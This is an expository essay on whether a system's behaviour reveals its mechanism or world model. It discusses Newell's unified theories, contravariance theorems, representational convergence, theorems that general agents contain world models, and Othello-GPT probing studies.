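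Until they have such a list, they can ask many questions picked at random from the whole range of uses. Shieber's calculation with the darts supports this approach, because it needed no assumption about how a machine might go wrong. For leap years, that would mean testing a few hundred random years. But fewer than one year in a hundred is a century year that breaks the four-year pattern, so a machine that treats every fourth year as a leap year would still score about 99%. The examiner has to add hard cases she already knows about, such as 1900.

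## Whether more and harder tasks leave fewer mechanisms

Suppose an examiner has asked a machine enough questions, including hard ones, to be confident that it is competent across a wide range. If the narrowing thesis about mechanisms is right, she has also learned something about how the machine works, because fewer mechanisms could have done so well. Psychologists faced a version of this problem in the 1970s, when they had many experiments on people but little agreement about what the results meant.

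### Newell's case for one model of many tasks

In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1972), the psychologist and AI pioneer Allen Newell listed 59 phenomena his colleagues had discovered and 24 either-or questions they asked about them, such as whether people process things one at a time or all at once. He compared asking these questions to playing twenty questions and complained that nobody ever seemed to get an answer.

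He blamed the fact that one person can do the same task in very different ways. Someone counting dots on a screen, for example, might stop early because she knows there are never more than five. Whenever a result looked awkward, a psychologist could suppose that people had used another method. Anderson made a similar point about mental images six years later.

Newell wanted psychologists to build a single program that would read the instructions for every experiment and carry them out. He compared the problem to working out a computer's machine language from the outputs of its programs, without seeing any code. Almost any machine language can express almost any method, so one program's output reveals little about the language. But each language makes some operations slow and others fast, and each uses memory differently. Newell thought psychologists could use these differences to identify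 the system if they analysed a large and diverse enough set of tasks.

Suppose a psychologist has a separate model for each of ten experiments, and each model has three adjustable timings, so she can adjust thirty numbers to fit her data. A single model with six timings has to fit all ten experiments with the same six values. If fetching an item from memory takes 50 milliseconds in one experiment, it has to take 50 milliseconds in the others. Newell praised a thesis by Donald Dansereau that took a similar approach. Dansereau modelled how people multiply numbers such as 17 and 638 in their heads, but he estimated the model's timings from separate small experiments instead of adjusting them to fit the multiplication data.

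Newell wrote in his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition* that "it is one mind that minds them all", and he presented a program called Soar as an example of a unified theory. According to his *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* (1992), Soar covered typing, memory, logic puzzles, language and some of child development. He still called it one possible example and said that psychology needed several attempts, so even he didn't think that covering many tasks had ruled out all other theories.

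*Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995) objects that Newell had not dealt with irrelevant specification. A program has to specify every detail before it will run, including details the theory leaves open, such as which of two rules to check first. If either order would work for every task, more tasks won't show which one people use.

Newell's argument also requires that the different tasks use the same machinery. If people type with one part of the brain and solve logic puzzles with another, data on typing will be of little help in explaining how they solve puzzles. Newell accepted that the mind has parts but thought that they work together closely enough to need a single theory.

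### Fewer solutions to harder tasks

Newell asked how an investigator could choose between theories of one system, whereas the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins ask how many different systems could succeed at a task. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), they propose that, for networks of a given size, harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions are likely to be more alike. They call this the contravariance principle. They wanted to explain why artificial neural networks trained to recognise objects resemble the visual parts of the brain, although nobody designed them to.

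Experimenters often simplify a task to control it, but a simple task has many solutions, and a model that solves it may work nothing like the brain. Based on this principle, Cao and Yamins recommend that neuroscientists study harder tasks with natural images and sounds.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, apply the idea to the number of tasks. Their "multitask scaling hypothesis" is that fewer representations are competent for a larger number of tasks than for a smaller number. A representation here is the list of numbers a network produces internally for each input. It is therefore part of the mechanism, and the hypothesis doesn't depend on what anyone takes the numbers to be about.

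A small example shows when this is true. A sorting machine in a warehouse handles four kinds of parcel and has to make up to three decisions about each:

| Kind of parcel | Which shelf? | How many porters? | Inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Small and light | lower | one | no |
| 2. Small and heavy | lower | two | yes |
| 3. Large and light | upper | one | yes |
| 4. Large and heavy | upper | two | no |

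The machine can treat some of the four kinds of parcel as the same, and there are 15 ways to group them, from all together to all apart. If the machine only has to choose a shelf, it must never group a small parcel with a large one. It can still group or separate kinds 1 and 2, and likewise kinds 3 and 4, so 4 groupings are adequate. If it also has to call the right number of porters, it must never group a light parcel with a heavy one, which leaves only the grouping that keeps all four kinds apart. Adding inspections rules out no more groupings, because a machine that tells all four kinds apart can already pick out the parcels whose weight is odd for their size.

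A hundred extra tasks that depend only on size, such as choosing a van or a price, would leave the same 4 groupings as the shelf task alone. But a single task that required a different action for each kind of parcel would leave only one. The effect depends on how much each task constrains the machine, so counting tasks is no better a measure than counting a thermostat's senses. Strictly, the multitask hypothesis should say "no more representations" instead of "fewer", because anything that solves all N tasks also solves any M of them. Extra tasks can therefore never add solutions, but they don't have to remove any.

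The surviving grouping can also be implemented in many ways. If the machine stores the kind of parcel with two on/off switches, there are 24 ways to assign the four settings to the four kinds. In 8 of them, one switch records size and the other records weight. In another 8, one records size and the other records whether to inspect the parcel, so the machine has to combine both switches to find the weight. In the remaining 8, one records weight and the other records whether to inspect. All 24 work perfectly for all three tasks, and the switches could be relays or transistors.

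The number of solutions also depends on how big the system can be. Suppose a program is 1,000 bits long and each new requirement rules out half of the remaining programs. After 900 requirements, about 10³⁰ programs still work. If programmers use 2,000 bits to make the same requirements easier to meet, about 10³³¹ programs work. More capable systems are usually bigger, so the extra room may add solutions faster than the harder tasks remove them.

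Huh and colleagues nevertheless expect bigger networks to be more alike, because a bigger network is more likely to contain the best solution and because training tends to find simple solutions, especially in bigger networks. These may be good reasons, but they are about which solutions training finds. If a network could have worked in many other ways, an observer still has many possible mechanisms to consider, unless she knows how it was trained and what that kind of training favours.

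### The contravariance theorems

Cao and Yamins did not define "hard" or "few" mathematically. Yamins and Nayebi do so for artificial neural networks in *Contravariance Theory* (2026), and prove that, under certain conditions, two networks that do the same task must match internally.

A network of this kind has layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common one is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

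Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if weighted sums of one network's values, plus constants, give the other's values. They are strongly aligned if each unit in one network matches a single unit in the other, apart from a change of scale. For example, network A might have one unit for a parcel's size, s, and one for its weight, w, both measured relative to the average. Network B has one unit for s + w and another for s − w. Half the sum of B's two values is s, and half their difference is w. The networks are therefore weakly aligned, but they are not strongly aligned because no unit in A matches a unit in B.

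The difference shows up after ReLU, as two parcels illustrate:

| Parcel | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = −1, w = 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| s = 0, w = −1 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Network A now has the same values for both parcels and network B doesn't, so no weighted sum of A's values can recover the difference between the parcels. If the two networks are also weakly aligned at the next layer, and both use these units, the units can't have been arranged so differently. A ReLU unit counts as used if some of the task's inputs make it positive, others make it negative, and the next layer uses its output.

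This is the idea behind the "weak–strong equivalence" theorems. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by m, the fewest units in a given layer that any network of the same general design could use and still do the task to a given standard. If the layer has d units and the networks are weakly aligned both there and at the next layer, at least a share m/d of the units must match. For a layer of 100 units and a task that needs at least 60 of them, at least 60% must match. If the task needs only 5, the guarantee falls to 5%. Widening the layer to 1,000 units without making the task harder lowers the guarantee for the 60-unit task to 6%.

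These theorems start from two layers that already agree, whereas the "zippering" theorems need agreement at only one layer, near the end of the network. They work backwards from it to derive strong alignment at the earlier layers, since a mismatch in one layer would usually produce a mismatch in the next. The networks must be minimal, roughly meaning that no unit in a layer duplicates or cancels what others do. Even then there are exceptions, but they make up a vanishingly small part of all possible weight settings.

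If a network has no superfluous parts, very few mechanisms could produce its behaviour, as with the smallest state machine that produces a given behaviour. But behaviour alone doesn't show whether a real network has superfluous parts.

### Whether large networks meet the conditions

Two networks that gave exactly the same scores for every input would agree at their last layer, which is enough to start the zippering argument. Equal accuracy is a much weaker condition, because two classifiers can both be right 90% of the time and make different mistakes, in which case the exact theorem doesn't apply.

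A version of the theorem for approximate agreement allows small differences, but its guarantee depends on how much an error can grow from one layer to the layer before it. If an error could double at each step, going back ten layers would multiply the squared error, which the formula uses, by about a million. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated these growth factors for real networks, so nobody can yet say how much matching the theorem guarantees in a network with dozens of layers.

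They also have not measured whether large networks are minimal, but they argue that m/d is probably not tiny. A network may have far more weights than it needs and still use most of the units in a layer. Bigger language models also keep getting better at predicting text, which suggests that the extra units do something useful.

That is some evidence, but a better test would be to train a narrower network on the same task. If one with half as many units in the layer does equally well, the task needs at most half of them. Engineers can often train small networks to copy large ones, or remove units from a trained network, with little loss of performance, so large networks are unlikely to be strictly minimal. Yamins and Nayebi themselves list pruning and narrower layers among the experiments that would settle the question.

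The exceptions could also matter more than their number suggests. They have zero probability if all settings of the weights are equally likely, but training doesn't pick weights at random. The two researchers see no reason why training would favour the exceptions and leave the question for future work.

In transformers, the design behind today's language models, only some parts have units that must match. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. Under the theorems, two networks can arrange the residual stream differently even when they match unit by unit in the parts that feed it. In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues failed to find matching units in transformers for images. Yamins and Nayebi attribute this to Kapoor and colleagues looking in the residual stream, where a match was never guaranteed.

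### Equal scores and different behaviour

Researchers can see directly how much freedom a task leaves by training one network many times. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the part that gives the answer and in the order of the training examples.

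On ordinary test questions, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a system that only checks whether both sentences contain the same words would say it does. On these pairs, the copies scored from 0% to 66%.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification and found it in several other fields. For example, networks that detected eye disease equally well in ordinary tests differed more when the photographs came from a type of camera missing from the training data. The systems in both studies are old and were trained for narrow tasks, so we can't infer much about current language models from the size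 of these differences. But equal test scores still don't show what systems will do in cases outside the test.

These results count against inferring a mechanism from a good score, but they fit the narrowing thesis quite well. Requiring BERT to handle swapped sentences too would have ruled out many of the 100 copies, perhaps all of them. Any copies that passed might still work in different ways.

Biologists have found something similar in nerve circuits. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (Paclet and Duprat, 2026) describes a study that simulated twenty million versions of a rhythm-producing circuit in crustaceans. Versions with very different connection strengths, some a hundred times stronger than others, produced the same rhythm. In another experiment, two versions of a circuit in the crab's stomach behaved alike under normal conditions and under one disturbance, but differently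 under another.

Paclet and Duprat distinguish redundancy, where the parts are interchangeable, from degeneracy, where different parts happen to do the same job in the conditions observed. An observer who sees only whether the job gets done can't tell them apart. She has to change the conditions, and as the crab shows, not every change will help.

### The same picture from two networks

The 100 copies of BERT behaved differently once someone found the right test. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and colleagues, 2025) compares networks for which no such test exists within the task. Each network takes the position of a point and gives its colour, so its answers draw one picture, such as a skull. Someone can check every point, and the networks drew almost exactly the same picture.

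One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and bred new ones from them over many generations. The visitors arrived at a picture of a skull without having set out to draw one. Kumar and colleagues then trained another network with the same layout to draw that picture, using gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

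In the network from Picbreeder, changing a single weight could make the skull open and close its mouth or wink. Corresponding changes in the trained network distorted the picture in ways that made no sense for a face. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured and entangled because it separately handles things that belong together, such as the two halves of a symmetrical face, and mixes up things that are independent.

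This result is consistent with the contravariance theorems. Drawing one small picture is an easy task, and at least one of the networks probably had units to spare, so they weren't guaranteed to match. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models also have fractured representations, which could make them worse at learning new things and at being creative, but a comparison of networks that draw skulls can't establish that. It does show that a network's history can affect its organisation even when the layout and output are the same. Researchers have also found different algorithms in small networks that learned the same kind of arithmetic.

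### Whether large models are becoming alike

Huh and colleagues think large models are converging. They compared 78 vision models with different designs and training, and found that the models that did well on more tasks were more like each other than the weaker ones were. They also found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more its representations of captions resembled a vision model's representations of the pictures. They propose that all these models are approaching a single statistical model of reality, which they name after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

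They measure likeness by comparing which items each model treats as most similar to a given one. A vision model given a picture of a harbour and a language model given its caption score well if both place it near the same other harbours. Suppose each model lists the 10 nearest neighbours of an item among 1,000 others. Unrelated models would have about 0.1 neighbours in common on average, which gives a score of 0.01, while identical lists would score 1. When they compared language and vision models, the score rose with competence but reached only 0.16. They leave open whether the remaining gap is mostly noise or a sign that the models differ in important ways.

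Even a high score wouldn't establish how the models work. The measure depends on similarities between items, and rotating all of a model's internal values together preserves those similarities but can change the role of every unit.

Making networks wider or deeper can also raise their similarity scores without real agreement, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. When they corrected for this, much of the convergence disappeared on measures that compare the overall shape of two representations. Image models and text models still agreed about which items were close neighbours, so this part of Huh and colleagues' finding still held.

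If the models are becoming more alike, the tasks are only one possible cause. Most language models are transformers trained on overlapping collections of internet text. Huh and colleagues mention that researchers also tend to copy designs that suit the available chips and to aim for systems that think like people. According to Yamins and Nayebi, the family of designs and the training objective substantially affect how alike two language models are.

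The mathematical argument in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* relies more on shared data than on many tasks. It concerns networks that learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together. Suppose gulls appear in one scene in a hundred, the sea appears in one in a hundred, and both appear in one in a thousand. By chance, both would appear in only one scene in ten thousand, so they occur together ten times as often as expected. The network learns to give each pair a similarity equal to the logarithm of this ratio, up to a constant. If one network sees pictures of these scenes and another reads descriptions of them, both will learn the same similarities, provided neither the pictures nor the descriptions leave anything out.

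Real captions leave out a lot, and Huh and colleagues found that models agreed more when the captions were more detailed. This supports the argument about shared information, but it isn't evidence that wider competence causes convergence, because only the captions changed.

Comparisons with brains help separate some of the causes, because brains don't learn to see from internet data. Yamins and Nayebi note that untrained networks already predict brain responses well above chance, which must be due to their design. Training usually improves the match, and networks that perform better on the task tend to match better, so design can't fully explain the match. But brains and networks both process natural images, so the improvement could come from what those images have in common as well as from the difficulty of recognising objects in them.

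To isolate the effect of task difficulty, Huang and colleagues varied it in 2025 while keeping the kind of network the same. They used recurrent networks, which feed their own earlier values back in. Yamins and Nayebi report that when the task was harder, networks trained from different random starts became more alike in how their activity changed over time, but their weights became more different. This is good evidence that difficulty narrows how a network carries out a computation, at least in that kind of network. Whether harder tasks leave fewer mechanisms also depends on how finely someone describes a mechanism, because the harder task left fewer patterns of activity but a wider range of weights that produce them.

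Huh and colleagues don't extend their hypothesis to special-purpose systems. A program that predicts protein structures and a car that follows lanes may have little in common. For a single job, a shortcut that ignores most of reality may work better than an accurate picture of it.

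## What a general agent's choices reveal about its world

A system that pursues many goals in one environment seems to need more information about how that environment behaves than a car that only follows lanes, and an observer might be able to recover that information from what the system does. This is the narrowing thesis about world models. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of it that assumes nothing about how the system works inside.

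Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people use "world model" for many things, including learned simulators and video generators. Richens and colleagues use the term only for a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, with a limit on how wrong the estimates can be.

### States, actions and goals

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. For each state, action and next state, the transition probability P is the chance that taking the action in the first state leads to the next state. These probabilities don't change over time. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other.

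For example, suppose a robot works in a building with a sticky door. One of its states is standing at the closed door, and one of its actions is pushing. A push opens the door with probability P = 0.3, and the robot can always return to the closed door and try again.

The simplest goals are to reach some state now, at the next step, or eventually. More complex goals put several of these in order or join alternatives with "or". In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

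A policy is a rule that picks an action based on the goal and everything that has happened so far. The theorem allows for imperfect agents. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, the agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

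### An either-or bet

Suppose an observer wants to learn P from the robot's choices. She gives it a goal with two alternatives, both of which require it to flash a light and then push the door ten times. If it flashes red, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it flashes green, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so its only real decision is which light to flash.

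| k | Chance of at most k openings (red) | Chance of more than k openings (green) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | green |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | green |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | green |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | red |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | red |

A perfect robot switches from green to red at k = 3, so the observer can calculate that P is between about 0.26 and 0.36. If the goal involved 1,000 pushes, the range would be only about a thousandth wide. She could find the switch in about ten questions by starting with the middle k and halving the remaining values each time. She also doesn't need to watch the robot push the door, since the colour of the light gives her the answer.

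An imperfect robot may switch at the wrong step. With a failure rate of 0.4, it could choose red at k = 2, one step too early, because red succeeds 62% as often as green there. It couldn't switch at k = 1, where red succeeds only 18% as often.

### How accurate the estimate is

Richens and colleagues prove that the observer's estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, goals of depth 51 give an estimate within 0.1 of P, and goals of depth 5,001 give one within 0.01. Ten times the accuracy takes about a hundred times the depth. Depth 51 corresponds to 25 pushes, because each push uses two sub-goals, one for pushing the door and one for the result, and the light adds one to the total.

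The proof uses the agent's switching point, k*. An agent with a failure rate of at most δ can't switch where one of the two bets is very unlikely to win. The chance of at most k* openings and the chance of at least k* openings must both be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which is one half for a perfect agent and one eleventh for an agent with δ = 0.9. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random number lands far from its average. For m pushes, it implies that k* is within √(mP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) of the average number of openings, mP. Dividing by m and replacing m with (n − 1)/2 gives the bound.

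According to this formula, even a poor agent reveals a lot if it can handle long goals. When P is 0.5, estimating it to within 0.1 requires goals of depth 51 with a perfect agent, 101 with an agent that does half as well as possible, and 501 with one that does a tenth as well as possible.

But an agent's failure rate usually rises as goals get longer. If it does one step 90% as well as possible and a goal requires that step 50 times in a row, its chance of success falls to about 0.5% of the best possible. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any failure rate below 1, an imperfect agent that has no memory and doesn't act at random will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. The bound still holds for any fixed depth, but few imperfect agents will meet its conditions at great depth.

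The bound is also of little use for rare events. If a push opens the door only 1% of the time, the bound at depth 51 guarantees only that the error is at most about 0.02, so an agent could treat the door as never opening and still satisfy the theorem.

### Agents with only immediate goals

A companion theorem covers agents whose goals must all be met one step after they act. Even if such an agent is perfect, an observer can't use its choices to bound any single transition probability.

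Suppose the robot wants the door to be open at the next step and can either push or wait. It would push whether pushing worked 1% of the time and waiting never did, or pushing worked 99% of the time and waiting 98%. In an immediate choice like this, the robot compares one action with another, so its choice shows at most which action is better. With the coloured lights, both alternatives involved the same action, so the robot had to compare the chance that pushing works with the chance that it doesn't. Even a bet on a single push would show whether P is above or below one half.

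To prove the theorem, Richens and colleagues consider an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every action then serves every immediate goal equally well, so whatever the observer has seen the agent do is consistent with this environment. The probabilities of these effects could have any values, so the observer can't rule out any value of P.

Actions with nearly the same effects work almost as well as exact ties, which may never occur in reality. Suppose a fixed lottery picks the next state 99% of the time whatever the agent does, and the action has its usual effect the other 1%. The differences between actions are a hundred times smaller, but the better action is still better for every immediate goal, so a perfect agent would still choose it. By changing the lottery, we can give P almost any value from 0 to 1.

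Similarly, nobody could recover a rate of cooling from the thermostat's switching rule. But an agent with only immediate goals isn't necessarily narrow in other ways. In an environment with 20 states, it could be perfect at reaching any of the 2²⁰ (more than a million) sets of states it might be given as goals. An agent that could only bet on one door would have far fewer goals, yet its choices would reveal P for that door. So for world models, the kind of goal an agent can handle matters more than the number.

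### Recovering a model from imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues tried the method on agents too unreliable for their theorem. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most 5 possible results in any state. They then trained agents on records of between 500 and 10,000 random steps. All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered probabilities were nevertheless fairly accurate on average, especially for the agents with more training:

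| Steps of training | Average error, depth 10 | Average error, depth 50 | Average error, depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Going beyond depth 100 made almost no difference, probably because the agents' own mistakes then limited accuracy. The environment has 100 state-action pairs, so 10,000 steps give about 100 observations of each. Someone who estimated a probability of 0.2 by counting outcomes in 100 observations would typically be off by about 0.03. The method therefore seems to have recovered most of what the best agents had learned.

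However, these agents were model-based, meaning that each one estimated the transition probabilities from its training data and used them to plan. The experiment shows that an observer can recover such a model from choices alone, but not that an agent not designed to have a model would contain one.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) studies agents that learn Q-values, which are estimates of how well each action will serve a given goal, and derives a world model from them. For a simulated robot arm with four goals, the Q-values were only roughly right, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the extracted model had an error of 0.00012. In a small grid of four rooms, one goal was enough to recover the model when each move had a predictable result, while a version with random teleporting took 20 goals.

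An agent with very few goals can thus hold far more information about its environment than its choices reveal. But someone who sees only the agent's actions can't extract that information, because doing so requires access to the Q-values.

### Choosing by chance and seeing only part of the world

The original theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption but needs a failure rate below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to pick the red or green light would succeed exactly half the time, so its failure rate on these bets would never exceed one half, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the door. The guarantee is also weaker. For a perfect agent with P = 0.5 and 25 pushes, the possible error grows from 0.1 to about 0.18.

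Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The bet on 25 pushes covers all 2²⁵ sequences of results, or about 34 million. Each of his goals involves just two sequences, such as one opening or several failures in a row. Suppose the robot would rather bet on three failures in a row than on one opening, but prefers one opening to four failures in a row. If it is a perfect agent, P must be between about 0.28 and 0.32. Simpler goals make the result more relevant to real systems, since few of them will ever need to pursue a goal like making a door open at most 12 times in 25 pushes.

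His results also cover agents that see only part of their environment, although the goals still refer to its true states. In an extreme case, all the states look the same to the agent. The best it can do is flash a light and then move at random, which eventually pushes the door often enough, though the agent can't tell when. The theorem doesn't penalise it for taking too long. The agent still has to be sensitive to P to flash the right light, but Cifuentes notes that an agent whose goals concerned only what it could observe might not need to be.

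In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) defines the agent's goals in terms of observations and requires the agent to do well only on average. An observer can then recover a set of predictions about what the agent will see. Yes-or-no bets aren't enough for this, because a perfect agent bets "yes" whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi therefore lets the agent choose between betting on an event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning.

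Suppose there are ten lotteries, with winning probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95. If a perfect agent prefers the event to the first three lotteries but not to the others, its choices place the event's probability between 0.25 and 0.35. The midpoint, 0.30, is then at most 0.05 from the true probability. If the agent's average failure rate is 0.01, the guarantee weakens to a typical error of about 0.15.

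Nayebi also proves that an agent needs memory to do well on certain bets. The thermostat in the first section received a 20 both while the room was warming and while it was cooling. Suppose the next number has a 75% chance of being higher if the room is warming, and a 75% chance of being lower if it is cooling. An agent whose memory is in the same state in both cases has to bet the same way in both. It will be right 75% of the time in one case but only 25% in the other, a third of the best possible rate. An agent that rarely does much worse than the best possible on such bets must therefore remember whether the room was warming.

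Nayebi proves that if two agents do almost perfectly and remember only the distinctions their bets require, their memories must match, apart from the names of the states. This is an isomorphism between minimal systems, much like the uniqueness of the smallest machine with a given behaviour. It is also related to Yamins and Nayebi's results on contravariance, and like them it doesn't apply to systems with redundant parts. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this sort can prove that an agent must distinguish between states that its goals never test.

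### What the probabilities leave out about causes

Transition probabilities describe what happens after an action, but they don't fully explain why. Suppose a fire alarm and a sprinkler always come on together after someone presses a button. An agent that wants both on only needs to know what the button does. But if someone cuts the wire to the alarm, whether the sprinkler still comes on depends on which device triggers the other, and the original probabilities are the same either way.

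Richens and Everitt (2024) had earlier proved that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Together with the 2025 theorem, this implies that coping with new environments requires more information than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. The choices of a system that can pursue many goals can therefore reveal less about its world than those of a system that can also adapt to many environments.

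Nayebi also points out that an agent's choices may not show whether one action would have worked when another failed. Suppose pushing opens the door on half of all days and pulling also opens it on half. They could work on the same days or on opposite days, and an agent can be perfect at all the bets without distinguishing these cases.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem whose title, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", seems to settle the matter. If the theorem proved the claim in its title, even a good thermostat would have to be a model of the house.

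According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby's theorem proves only that, given several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby interpret this fixed pattern of responses as a model, but the pattern could be the same response to every state. For example, if leaving a heater on all the time kept a cold store's temperature steadiest, a heater that is always on would count as a model of the store.

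The newer theorems avoid this problem by requiring agents to do well on tests that call for different responses, so a regulator with only one response would fail many of them. The robot can't do well by always flashing green, because red is much better when k is high. Nayebi explicitly makes a similar assumption for yes-or-no bets, that "yes" is clearly right in a good share of them and "no" is clearly right in another.

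### From the policy to the agent

Richens and colleagues conclude that general agents "contain" world models and must have learned them. They prove that anyone with access to an agent's policy and a guarantee of its competence could work out the environment's transition probabilities. But they say they have not shown that the agent uses this information, for example to plan, and that they can't make deeper claims about what it knows.

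The mechanism behind the agent's choices also remains open. The experiment's environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. A table with the right answers to 25 bets about each of them would take 50,000 bits, or about six kilobytes. With this table and a short list of directions for getting from any state to any other, an agent could do everything the proof requires. A designer who knew the probabilities could have written the table, so the agent might not have learned anything itself. Shieber's argument that a lookup table would be impossibly large doesn't rule this out, because the proof needs so few bets. An agent that could handle every goal of depth 51 couldn't work this way, since the number of goals grows far too fast for any table, but many mechanisms more compact than a table would still be possible.

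Competence is also hard to establish, because the failure rate compares the agent with the best possible agent in the true environment. If a robot bets as though P were 0.3, an observer who sees only its lights can't tell whether P is 0.3 or the robot is wrong. She could count how often the door opens, but then she would learn P without the robot's help. She learns something new from the theorem only if she has another reason to trust the robot, such as its success on a random sample of similar bets about other doors.

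Lu and colleagues show how to certify an agent's model one transition at a time, which suits agents that understand some parts of their environment and not others. An online shopping agent, for example, might depend heavily on logging in correctly and hardly at all on most other pages. But their procedure takes the true transition probability as an input and checks the agent's choices against it, so it can show where an agent is reliable in a known environment but can't uncover the structure of an unknown one.

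The same method can be used without comparing the agent's behaviour with the true environment. Richens and colleagues note that if an agent acts nearly as well as possible according to its own world model, the method recovers that model, whether it is accurate or not. If a robot wrongly took P to be 0.3, the observer would recover 0.3. But this version assumes that the agent has a world model, so it can't be evidence that the agent has one.

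The theorem also does not settle what an agent's states are about. The observer describes the goals in terms of doors and pushes, so she has fixed the interpretation before the robot makes its first choice.

Poor performance can hide an accurate world model here too. Richens and colleagues accept that their method could miss the model if the agent plans badly enough, although looking inside the agent might find it.

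The theorem is partly a reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need explicit representations. If it holds, any general agent's policy must contain information about the environment's transition probabilities. But the agent needn't represent those probabilities explicitly, so a robot built in Brooks's way could satisfy the theorem if its reactions to different goals carried the same information.

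## Narrow AI systems tested beyond their usual task

The theorems about general agents don't cover a program that only names legal moves in a board game or only predicts where a planet will be next. Such a program could do its one job in many ways. To find out which one it uses, researchers give it tasks its training never required, or change its internal values and see how its output changes. They have done this most thoroughly with a small network that plays Othello.

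### Othello-GPT and the hidden board

Othello is a two-player game played on a board of 64 squares. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of her own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of the squares where the players had put their discs, without any colours, rules or pictures of the board. After training, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time in games it had not trained on, compared with 93% before training.

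The model could have memorised games, learned which squares tend to follow which, or kept track of the board. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the copy's error rate on the ordinary test games was still only 0.02%.

The researchers used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the network. A probe is a small, separate classifier that takes the network's internal values after a move and predicts whether each square is empty, black or white. Their best probe misclassified 1.7% of the squares, while the same kind of probe misclassified at least 25% when applied to an untrained network. A simpler probe, which could only take weighted sums of the values, misclassified more than 20% even with the trained network.

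In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) worked out why the simple probe had failed. The network's values record whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A probe for black or white has to reverse its answer after every move, which a weighted sum can't do. When they trained the simple probe to predict "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, it was correct for 99.6% of the squares.

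A probe may find information that the network never uses. Nanda and colleagues therefore changed the internal values so that one of the opponent's discs would read as the player's own. Judged by the legal moves on the altered board, the network's choices averaged 2.7 errors before the change and 0.1 after it. In similar experiments, Li and colleagues also altered boards into positions that no legal game could reach. The network's choices still fitted the altered boards, so it can't simply have been recalling a game with the same position.

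*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes earlier research as showing that the network updates the board after each move and then works out which moves are legal. But researchers who traced the calculations in more detail suspect that it works out the board with a "bag of heuristics", a large number of independent rules that each apply to a small part of the board. One rule might cover only the case in which a move at A4 traps a disc on B4 against one on C4. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also contains a more compact procedure.

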